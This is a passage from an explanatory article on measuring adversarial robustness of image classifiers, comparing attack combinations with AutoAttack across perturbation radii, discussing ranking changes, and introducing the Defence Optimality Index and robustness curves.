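| Networks where it matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual radius | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack at the usual radius | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

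The l2 result is the most convincing. At the usual radius, even the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image. On one ImageNet network, 12,000 queries reduced robust accuracy from 20.3 to 15.5 percent.

The l1 advantage required more computation. At the usual l1 radius, AutoAttack used at most 3,682 queries per image, and the 4,000-query combination matched or beat it on only 2 of the 13 networks.

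In l∞, AutoAttack is still the better test at the usual radius. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the combination on eight of the 13 networks and tied on four, one of which had a robust accuracy of zero. The combination gave a lower figure on the remaining network. Scionis and colleagues point out that they chose the combinations for the whole curve, not for this radius.

Linear interpolation between tested radii may also have put AutoAttack at a disadvantage. Suppose its robust accuracy is 40 percent at radius 0.6, 20 percent at 0.8 and 10 percent at 1. If the evaluator tests only 0.6 and 1, interpolation gives 25 percent at 0.8, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, interpolation makes it look stronger. The average gap in l∞ is about 0.3 points, small enough for such errors to matter. The results at the usual radius involve no interpolation,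 and in l2 they support the same conclusion as the curves.

### How the rankings changed

Scionis and colleagues then used AutoAttack to rank the networks at each of ten radii. In l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. In l∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these moves may reflect small differences, because at very large radii the networks still classify only a few images correctly, and a single image can change the order.

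One large reversal involves the CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together. At the usual l2 radius of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 58.9 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for a network trained only against l∞ attacks, but its accuracy was the higher of the two at larger radii. In l∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that changed order beyond the usual radius.

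### A score for the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues introduce the Defence Optimality Index (DOI) to rank defences without choosing a radius. For each image, they take the largest distance among all the networks. These distances describe an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network for that image. The index is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under the imaginary network's curve.

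Since the area under a curve is the mean distance, the index can be written as

DOI = Σ d̂ᵢ / Σ Dᵢ

where d̂ᵢ is the distance that the attacks found for image i on the network, and Dᵢ is the largest such distance on any network. (This assumes that the attacks found an adversarial example for every image.) The denominator is the same for every network, so the index ranks them exactly by mean distance. Adding a very robust network to the comparison can lower the other scores, but it can't change their order.

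The index therefore also has the weaknesses of the mean. Raising one image's distance from 1 to 2 improves the score ten times as much as raising another's from 0 to 0.1, even if nobody cares about perturbations larger than 0.5. Using the whole curve can also change how networks rank. In the l∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues came first with a score of 87.7 percent, ahead of one by Cui and colleagues with 83.8, although Cui's network was slightly more robust at 8/255, by 67.9 to 66.7 percent. Scionis and colleagues advise readers to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose, which brings back the choice of radius that the index was meant to avoid.

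An older area score, from *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), averages the relative loss of accuracy between two chosen radii, so a score of 0 means that accuracy never falls. If the lower radius is zero, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image as a cat gets this perfect score, even though its accuracy is only 10 percent. The DOI avoids this problem by giving misclassified images a distance of zero.

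Scionis and colleagues also suggest using curves to reject weak defences early. They argue that if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, further queries can't reverse the result. This is true only if the established network's curve stays fixed, but that curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it below the new network's. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can also be too high for networks that mask their gradients, because all the attacks in the pool use gradients.

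### Reporting both

A fixed radius gives a definite claim that an attack can refute, and it lets the evaluator use all the computation to test robustness at that radius. The l∞ results against AutoAttack suggest that this focus still helps. But the radius is often chosen by convention. Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the usual values, and the robustness ranking of their CIFAR-10 networks changed between radii used in the literature.

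It is better to report robust accuracy at the claimed radius and also show the curve around it. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, because a curve that levels off above zero indicates a faulty attack. For comparing defences, though, the radii at which a person would still recognise the images matter most.

Results from bounded attacks can go into the same curve, because every successful perturbation gives an upper bound on the image's distance. In the ten-image example, PGD broke image 4 with a perturbation of size 0.5, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.55. Taking the smallest successful perturbation for each image gives a robust accuracy of 7/10 at radius 0.45, 3/10 at 0.5 and 2/10 at 1. A reader who saw only the 3/10 would not know that accuracy is more than twice as high at a slightly smaller radius. Part of this difference may arise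 because PGD ran only at 0.5, and it might have broken image 4 at a smaller radius. Running PGD again at 0.45 would help check this.
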